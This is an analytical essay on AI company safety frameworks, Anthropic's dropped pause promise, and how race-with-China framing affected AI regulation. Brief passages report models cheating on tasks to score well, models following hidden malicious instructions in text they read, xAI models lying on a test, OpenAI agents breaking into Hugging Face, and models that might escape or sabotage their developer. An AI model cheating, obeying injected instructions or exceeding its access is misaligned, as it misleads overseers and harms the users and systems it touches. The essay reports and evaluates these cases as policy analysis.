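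Competitors copied the idea quickly. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Eleven companies besides Anthropic have now adopted one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because governments were also asking for these frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the major American AI companies promised world leaders that they would maintain them. xAI published a full framework six months after the deadline it had accepted there, and might never have written one without that commitment.

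California and New York then passed laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, that require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to much the same. Anthropic (2026) counts these rules as a success for its policy. But as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, lawmakers left the content of the frameworks and most of the checking to the companies. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions.

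Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a document to comply with it. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, found this document much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance document in May and said that its older, voluntary framework remained the foundation of its approach. Companies have an understandable reason to keep ambitious targets out of their compliance documents, since they could be fined for missing them. As a result, although the law requires every frontier developer to have a framework, the most demanding promises stay in documents that the companies can rewrite whenever they like.

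### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 no longer includes the promise to pause, and Anthropic published an account of what had and hadn't worked.

Anthropic's old policy had forced it to build better safeguards. To meet ASL-3, the level aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, it developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It switched on the safeguards in May 2025 and considered the cost reasonable. Some other companies have since added similar filters for biological weapons.

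Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing one of its thresholds would be a clear warning it could use to persuade governments and competitors to act. But when its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and those results were still ambiguous. More powerful models had also come out by the time such studies finished.

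Anthropic had expected governments to help with precautions too demanding for one company, but they moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Some of these precautions may be impossible for any company alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft by the most capable states, which concluded that this level of security is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

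Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise is that the danger depends on what every developer does. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argues that if a careful developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before it had to pause, because it expected the drawbacks of keeping the promise to be too great.

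The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it thinks every developer should be able to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as today's | Individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
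| Replace the few experts who could devise new ones | Apply equally strong safeguards to more kinds of request, and advise policymakers | Even well-funded groups are not much likelier to do so |
| Sabotage important work from inside a company or government | Report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk | The models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
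| Automate the work of leading research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test its models and publish the findings | Hostile states can't steal and misuse the model, staff can't misuse it, and it has no dangerous goals |

The middle column mostly lists what Anthropic will do, while the right-hand column lists results. Anthropic can complete every security project it has planned and still not make its models safe from a foreign intelligence service. It does expect to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it.

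Anthropic also publishes goals with dates and reports on its progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished, nearly three months early, an automated system for finding ways round its biological-weapons filters. The system was meant to match or beat all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. This is useful work, and the date made it easy to notice, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

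### Was it right to drop it?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later came to agree with most of it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which Anthropic believed would leave it behind and unable to do useful safety research. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that it was adding very little to a danger others had already created. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

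But they think a real pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. They don't expect the same effect from a published report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is too high and releases the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing as much in return.

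Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, said the old promise had also created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could have meant stopping. That makes removing the promise easier to defend. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to the pressure, but a rule that punishes a company for finding a danger gives it a reason to look less hard, which is a problem for any promise that depends on the company's own tests.

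Most critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but object to how Anthropic had used it. In 2023 an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, told a sceptic online that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus with the Sirens. Semafor reports that an Anthropic board member later used the same image to describe what the company was giving up. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should never have published it, and should be held to account for breaking a promise.

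Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the sharpest complaint. He pointed out that people want commitments they can rely on in bad conditions, and argued that Anthropic had used this one to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary rules when governments were more willing to impose real ones. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepted part of this. He said that he and other employees had shown poor judgement in making the promise sound more ironclad than it was, and that it had played some part in recruitment. But he thought voluntary commitments had been meant to make later laws more likely by showing that such rules could work, and he considers version 3.0 a better policy.

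If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about recruitment, the promise attracted recruits years before it required any sacrifice. A company that builds filters has to spend the money now, while one that promises to stop in some future emergency gains recruits and goodwill immediately and may never stop. Such promises are therefore an easy way to compete on safety, and the people who reward them should discount them heavily. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and says that AI companies break almost every promise to do something expensive and safe later.

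A reader of thezvi's post complained that people who worry about AI had criticised Anthropic more harshly for breaking its promise than OpenAI for promising less. If that continues, the sensible policy for companies is to promise nothing. But if nobody objects when a company breaks its word, the people who might have rewarded its next promise will have no reason to believe it.

In April, Anthropic added to its policy that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. thezvi had promised to admit he was wrong if it ever made a real sacrifice to pause for long. In November, Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Six weeks is probably too short to meet his condition, but it is more than most critics expected from a company that had just dropped its own promise.

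### What happens if a competitor is careless?

Anthropic had always allowed itself to loosen its restrictions under some conditions, and those conditions became broader over time. Under the 2023 policy, it could do so only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, published in October 2024, it could do so if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

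Google DeepMind and OpenAI added similar clauses within months. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it followed the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to cover the case of another developer releasing a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements. It also says that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that OpenAI's safeguards would stay stronger than the competitor's.

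Anthropic was first with both the framework and the exception, and the same two companies followed both times. This is awkward for the theory, because it suggests that companies that watch each other closely can learn to add an exception as easily as a safeguard. However, nobody has shown that either company copied its clause from Anthropic, and any lawyer might have suggested one.

OpenAI's clause is fairly demanding compared with what Anthropic has now, because OpenAI has to justify doing less. Until version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others fell short. Williams and Freund explain that it now starts from weaker ones and will adopt the stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

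If every developer waits for the others, none will be safe, even if they all keep their word. But the same kind of clause could also help, because a company that hesitates to adopt an expensive safeguard alone might go ahead if its competitors had promised to match it. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are clearly more effective, if it can do so at a comparable cost. Williams and Freund praise this promise as support for a race to the top. The promise takes effect only if a competitor goes first and there is strong evidence that its safeguard works. Competitors will rarely have that evidence for precautions inside a company, such as limits on what its own staff can do with a model, unless an outsider checks.

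OpenAI's current framework may not last long. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that it had mostly written in 2023. Whether OpenAI keeps the clause about competitors will be a good indication of how much it still expects to need that clause.

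### Have standards risen?

Max Tegmark's campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, has graded AI companies on safety since 2024. A panel of outside experts grades each company against an absolute standard. In the first edition, Anthropic got a C and the other five got a D+ or worse, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted as *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a C+ or C and everyone else was in the D range, according to Fortune (2025).

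The three leaders barely moved after that. In July 2026 Anthropic had a C+ and the other two had a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, where an A is worth 4. xAI and DeepSeek slipped from a D to an F, and Mistral also got an F. Not much can be concluded from the grades, because they average the opinions of a few experts, who choose how to weigh the evidence. If they are informative, the two companies closest to Anthropic improved and then stopped improving, and some of the others got worse.

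The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more useful for its details than for its grades. Its panel found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It praised OpenAI's use of outside testers and Meta's rewards for people who find dangerous flaws. But it also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors do. It said the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical limits and truly independent audits. The panel couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind, other than the executives, had the power to stop a release, and it noted that OpenAI's leadership could overrule the safety advisers.

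So standards have risen most in documentation and testing, which seldom delay a product by much. They have fallen, or never risen, where a safeguard would let someone stop a release. We would expect this pattern if competition spreads only safeguards that earn companies more than they cost. Classifiers are the best counterexample, because a few companies copied them even though they cost money and annoy some users. Perhaps they did so because outsiders can easily test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon.

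Copying a framework is also much easier than obeying it. xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher found that a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the rule didn't apply to coding models. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. In February 2026, OpenAI declared that one of its models had reached a high level of hacking ability. Its framework seemed to require that such a model have safeguards against pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the rule applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

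Google updated a version of its Gemini model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary version. Google first said its existing safety evaluations still covered the model, and later said it had run more. Gallagher suspects the update was running on a new model, which Google announced a week later. None of these cases led to a known accident, but each company interpreted its own rule in a way that let it release its product, and nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule it.

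Better measurement could help with this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in December 2026 the company Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests of many developers' models. One test counts how often a model cheats to get a good score on a task. OpenAI's best model cheated 0.8% of the time, two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, and one of Google DeepMind's smaller models 62.8%. In another test, attackers hid malicious instructions in text the model had to read. Within 15 attacks, Google's newest models followed the instructions 2.3% to 2.5% of the time, the lowest rates, while an Nvidia model followed them 94.3% of the time.

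Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, hopes the results will start a race to the top. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a possible conflict of interest when an OpenAI model comes first, although Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls what it publishes. His hope is reasonable for cheating and hidden instructions, because customers lose money when their AI agent cheats or follows a stranger's hidden instructions. The tests provide much less evidence about whether a company guards its models from spies, or what it does with a model before anyone outside has seen it.

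Some expensive safeguards have come about anyway, for reasons other than competition. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its monitoring of its models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, at an overhead of about 20% in computing power. OpenAI said that the break-in wasn't the only reason for its new measures, but the accident and the public alarm seem to have influenced it more than any competitor's example did. By early December, members of Congress had also proposed three bills under which a new regulator could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If one of them passes, developers will have to take on some costs that competition never imposed on them.

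### Does the careful company have to be in front?

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in his theory. A leading company has more power to raise its competitors' safety standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi replies that a company that races on capability in order to compete on safety draws its rivals into both races, which isn't worth it if even the best company is far from safe enough. Amodei answers that careful work can make the risks very small. Raising everyone to Anthropic's standard is worth some extra speed if he is right, but if thezvi is right, the race mostly makes the danger arrive sooner.

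Amodei also concedes in a footnote that a company can have some of this influence without being in the lead. Anthropic's history suggests that the influence can be considerable. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of anything Anthropic had released, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months. Anthropic was arguably in the lead by February 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause.

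A document is much easier to copy than a pause, so Anthropic might have needed to be in the lead to get other companies to adopt anything more demanding. But its clearest success came when it was behind. A careful company that stayed a few months behind the frontier could still publish its methods and compete for the same researchers. It would give up some revenue, and it would have to study new dangers after the leader had created them.

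## Has the argument weakened regulation, market competition and cooperation?

A law can bind careless AI companies, while a careful competitor can only set them an example. Politicians have talked about beating China in many of the big fights over AI law, and critics of racing often say this talk has stopped such laws from passing. But the politicians also had other reasons for voting as they did.

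### California's two attempts

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

OpenAI had written to Wiener that AI was a matter for Congress because of its importance for American competitiveness and national security, which is a mild form of the race argument. Most opponents worried instead that companies would leave the state and that developers would stop releasing open models for fear of being sued. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, so it could miss small but dangerous ones. He didn't mention China or a race to build AI, only a race "to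 regulate a technology still in its infancy".

He did point out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor who fears losing them to Texas is also in a race, but with other states, and he would have the same fear if China had no AI industry. The veto is therefore poor evidence that the China argument blocks laws.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills.

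| Duty on developers | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Hire an outside auditor | Every year | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Yes | No |

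California's SB 53 kept the paperwork requirements but dropped every provision that could have stopped a release. New York's RAISE Act also lost its power to stop a release. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators had agreed to bring it close to California's law and to cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois then passed its own law, SB 315.

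Some states regulated frontier developers even when talk of a race was most intense, but California and New York imposed light rules, largely because they feared driving away business. Newsom had also asked a group of experts for advice after his veto, and they recommended starting with transparency.

### Washington against the states

The China argument had a clearer test in Congress in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that supporters warned America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The bill passed by a single vote, but it was an enormous package of taxes and spending, so few members can have based their vote on the AI clause alone. One member, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was in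 the bill.

In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Republican governors wanted to keep their states' powers, attorneys general from both parties objected, and parents' groups and musicians feared losing laws that protected children and singers' voices. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, Republicans controlled Congress, and their argument did not win enough support to pass the moratorium.

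Its supporters tried to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", sets up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatens to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration dislikes. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the result depends on judges. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act the following week, though the threat may have helped the people who were asking her to weaken the bill.

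Voters don't seem to want the override either. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress does, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Respondents came from opt-in online panels, so the exact percentages are less reliable than their order.

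### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, places duties on developers of general models, and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The stricter rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

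The official explanation for the delay is mostly that the technical standards companies need to comply were late. But the European Commission proposed it as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules and make Europe more competitive, after Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind. The United States also applied pressure. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". That same week, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI, which had been stuck for more than two years.

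The EU gave relief to banks, employers and manufacturers, but it did not postpone the duties on developers of the most capable general models, which have applied since August 2025. This suggests that ordinary worries about compliance costs mattered more than fear of losing a race to AGI, since that fear would have been an obvious reason to delay the developers' duties.

### Does giving up rules buy security?

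In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri accepts national security as the goal and asks whether dropping rules would help achieve it. He argues that the case for dropping them depends on three premises: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first makes a country safer even after accounting for the dangers of a hasty release.

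Abiri thinks leads in AI disappear within months. On a website where people compare two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China throughout. He attributes the convergence to falling costs, open models, and researchers who take their know-how with them when they change jobs.

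Some of the narrowing also comes from the tests, because the gap has to be small once both countries' models answer nearly every question correctly. The gap in people's ratings has also stopped shrinking; Stanford put it at 2.7% in March 2026. Past gaps also can't show what will happen when AI does most of the work of improving AI, which is when a lead is supposed to compound. The evidence therefore supports Abiri's argument well for the leads of 2024, but less well for a compounding lead, which is the kind that worries people most.

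On whether rules slow developers down, he offers examples of regulation working quickly:

- The median time American officials take to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, after Congress gave them fees from drug companies and later reformed the process.
- Financial start-ups that tested products under the British regulator's supervision got authorisation 40% faster than usual.
- IBM reported that new data standards cut the time it needed to clear other companies' data by 58%.

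These are good examples of efficient administration, but they don't show that rules impose no burden. A frontier model might be out of date after 9.9 months. The British start-ups were faster than companies going through the same regulator's ordinary process, but we don't know how fast they would have been with no process. IBM chose to adopt its standards, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a law.

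Abiri also gives examples of regulation that delayed companies or raised their costs. The Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while officials completed a security assessment. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. He concludes that how a government regulates matters far more than whether it does. This seems right, but it means someone has to check whether each proposed rule would cause delay, as advocates of racing ask.

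His strongest argument is about security. If rivals catch up within months, a country that rushes out a dangerous ability will soon face enemies that have it too. He expects this first with cyberattacks and disinformation, then biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control. The most capable models are American for now, so American rules cover the dangers that nobody else can create yet, even though they don't bind Chinese developers.

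Being first can help defenders, because a model that finds software flaws lets its owner repair them before an attacker has anything as good. But that benefit doesn't require a hasty public release. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, for use in defence.

### When a rule costs too much time

The evidence that leads are short is also the best reply advocates of racing have to Abiri. If China is about seven months behind, as Epoch AI has estimated, a rule that delays American developers by two weeks uses up around 7% of their lead. A wait as long as Baidu's would use up 86%. Someone who thinks the lead protects the country from a hostile dictatorship can reasonably accept the two-week delay and reject the longer wait.

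Delaying a model's release doesn't necessarily delay research, because its developer can train the next model while officials examine the finished one. The company loses sales and customer feedback, but its research slows little. A rule slows frontier development mainly if it stops training or limits how a company may use a model internally. Those rules are also the most likely to help if a model could escape during training or sabotage the company's own work. Even well-drafted rules therefore won't remove the conflict between speed and safety on the most serious risks.

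Compliance costs can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, as the Dodd-Frank example suggests. A start-up with 20 employees can't hire a compliance team the way a company with thousands can. Wiener dealt with this in SB 53 by placing most of the duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's rules have a wider scope, which makes the problem harder to avoid.

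Delays hurt ordinary users too. Questions about privacy delayed the EU launch of Google's chatbot Bard until July 2023, almost four months after its American launch. The wait annoyed Europeans but had no obvious effect on who led in AI.

Rules on permits and grid connections probably slow American AI more than AI laws do. A new data centre can wait years for a grid connection, whereas SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish documents and follow them. The race argument is therefore strongest for speeding up approval of data centres and power lines, which would bring more computing power, although people living nearby also have interests at stake. The argument is much weaker against state transparency laws, which its supporters have worked hard to override.

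### What the space race was like

Inga Ulnicane, who studies technology policy, objects to describing AI as a new space race. She argues that the description presents AI as something only one country can win when many could share it, pressures governments to regulate less, and favours high technology over social needs.

Each objection is fair as a warning, but the original space race is a poor example of the first two. The United States and the Soviet Union both badly wanted to win, yet they still agreed on rules. In January 1967, two and a half years before the Moon landing, they signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids any country to claim the Moon. Ulnicane's third objection fits the history better. On the eve of the Apollo 11 launch in 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought poor families to the launch site to protest how the country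 was spending its money.

International rules on AI have been much weaker so far. Abiri notes that the only firm commitment in the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park was to meet again. The G7 countries ask AI developers for reports, but these are voluntary. Abiri blames the race, in which each power fears that limits would hold it back more than its rival. *AI Technologies and International Relations*, a research review, describes a similar argument, that thinking in terms of an arms race hides what countries could achieve by working together.

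Fear of a rival probably explains some refusals to cooperate, most clearly on weapons. According to *Global, selective, or both?*, the National Security Commission on AI argued that the United States could not give up autonomous weapons by itself while its enemies kept theirs. But countries often begin with vague declarations even when they aren't competing, because they don't yet know what to promise. In September 2024 the United States, Britain and the EU signed a binding Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, though it exempts national security, where the race argument is strongest.

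### Antitrust and public money

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes the American government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of its AI companies. It says officials have used investment, executive power and "regulatory inaction" to push those companies ahead. A government that wants its AI companies to win also has a reason not to break them up. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

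Zuckerberg's argument didn't convince officials. In December 2020, during Trump's first term, the Federal Trade Commission sued to break up Facebook, now Meta. The company won in November 2025, but because the judge found that it faced strong competition from YouTube and Chinese-owned TikTok.

The Justice Department had more success against Google. In August 2024 a judge ruled that the company had illegally protected its monopoly in search. Google warned that the department's proposed remedies would damage America's technological leadership. A year after the ruling, the judge let Google keep its Chrome browser but banned exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. AI influenced his decision because he thought chatbots had begun to compete with search engines, a reason that does not depend on foreign competition in AI.

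The department had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, but dropped the demand in March 2025. Anthropic, a Google competitor in which Google had invested, had complained that a forced sale would hurt it. Apart from Google, Anthropic benefited most from the department's decision.

The race led more directly to weaker enforcement in a smaller case. In his Action Plan for winning the AI race, Trump told the Federal Trade Commission to review past cases that might burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the commission cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a tiny company whose software could produce fake customer reviews. The order concerned consumer protection rather than monopoly.

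The race argument has done more to attract public money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which Congress passed largely out of fear of China, offered about $39 billion for building and equipping chip factories. Most of it went to chipmakers, including Taiwanese and South Korean companies, rather than AI developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But that November, when OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee the company's borrowing, David Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

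AI Now cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed to meet its goals, and so did the Japanese project that had caused the alarm. Fear of a rival helped persuade officials to spend the money, but it was not evidence that the technology would work.

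Newcomers can still enter the market. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek all began in 2023 and released strong models within two years. But many of the new companies depend on older ones for chips, computing power and money. Amazon had promised Anthropic $8 billion by the end of 2024. The Federal Trade Commission published a report on such partnerships in January 2025 without bringing a case. Computing power costs so much that companies would be pushed into these deals even if no one talked about a race with China, so the race argument probably explains little of the concentration.

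### What the public thinks

Americans generally like the idea of leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 adults rated its importance at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, though the question didn't mention any trade-offs. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that only 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was, so a belief that America is already ahead doesn't explain the modest enthusiasm.

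The public gives safety a higher priority than competition with China. In September 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

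Polls that make people choose between the two goals are more revealing, and their wording varies considerably. Gallup's question did not mention China (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Fox News named China in its poll (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*), and Change Research told voters that China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A Politico poll asked about slowing down to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

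| Poll | Who answered | The choice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup | US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for the rules |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
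| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind | Split |

Naming China doesn't seem to change many minds by itself, since Fox News and Gallup got similar results. But Fox News didn't tell respondents that being careful might mean losing. Support looks weaker in the Politico poll, which mentioned falling behind, even though 63% of its respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. People may favor caution until they hear that it could mean falling behind, but the polls differ in too many other ways to be sure. For instance, Politico asked about slowing down, which is a bigger step than keeping rules.

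America's New Majority Project, an opinion-research group, reached a similar conclusion by 2024. It found that the threat of China leading in AI can weaken support for restrictions, but that rapid development is still a minority position. Like many organisations that pay for polls, it hopes its readers will use such findings. Jones (2026) discloses in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that the survey came from a campaign by artists and musicians.

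In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, most said that the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet they also preferred slowing AI down over stopping it or pressing on. These aims are hard to combine unless China slows down too. The promise that AI will benefit everyone has persuaded fewer people. Pew found that 51% expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and only 7% expect AI to narrow it.

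### Testing the words

Politicians may respond to the race differently from the public. In late 2021 researchers emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators and chose each one's message at random. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that stories raised the rate at which legislators clicked on links or signed up for an online seminar by 30%, compared with an email that only described the organisation. One story was about growing competition between America and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

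In the experiment, messages about economics and geopolitics did no better than messages about ethics with legislators of either party. A story about one man's arrest could get their attention as well as competition with China did. The experiment measured clicks rather than votes, and it took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when few legislators had a settled opinion on AI.

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, classified the metaphors in about 300,000 words of text on AI from the EU, Britain and the United States, much of it from committee hearings. Speakers from industry used the metaphor of a race far more consistently than anyone else. Civil servants spoke of a journey without saying where it led. Campaigners and academics used many metaphors, above all war.

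Stone thinks the campaigners accidentally help the companies. In his account, talk of war frightens people, but they don't find technology executives wicked enough to be the enemy, so they settle on a foreign state. Then they want their own country's companies to win. The explanation is ingenious, and China's growing prominence in the debate fits it. But he inferred it from the speeches and social media comments, without testing whether the metaphors changed anyone's mind. The polls count against the last step, since most Americans fear AI and still want the companies regulated.

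His classification also mixes warnings about the race with calls to win it, as even a perfect count of race metaphors would. One of his examples of race language is Dario Amodei telling senators that "as companies race to be the first", they should test and audit their models at regular checkpoints. Amodei was describing a race in order to ask for rules. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) has since explained the method, which sorts metaphors into 49 types so that different researchers can compare results.

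The best-known evidence that such metaphors matter is a Stanford study, described by Stone, in which about 500 people read the same crime statistics, with crime presented as either a beast or a virus. Those who read the beast version were more likely to want police and prisons, while the others were more likely to want social reform. But Gerard Steen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2014 and found that the metaphor had no effect. If a single metaphor changes opinions at all, the effect is probably small. Years of repetition by people in power might do more, but no experiment has tested that.

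### How much did the framing change?

Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* calls stories "central drivers" of AI law. Some American decisions fit that description. Trump's order against state laws gives the race as its reason, and the reversal of the Rytr case followed from a plan for winning it. But companies wanted a single national rulebook for ordinary commercial reasons, and would have lobbied for one even without a race. They also paid for much of the campaign, so they may have used the race because it was the most persuasive argument available.

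It is harder to tell why lawmakers weakened the state laws. They removed the duties that could have delayed a release, which a believer in the race would want, but so would a governor worried about jobs and tax revenue. The China argument may have made that choice easier to defend, but the public record doesn't show that it changed a decisive vote. The governor who vetoed SB 1047 and the courts that ruled on Meta and Google gave other reasons for their decisions.

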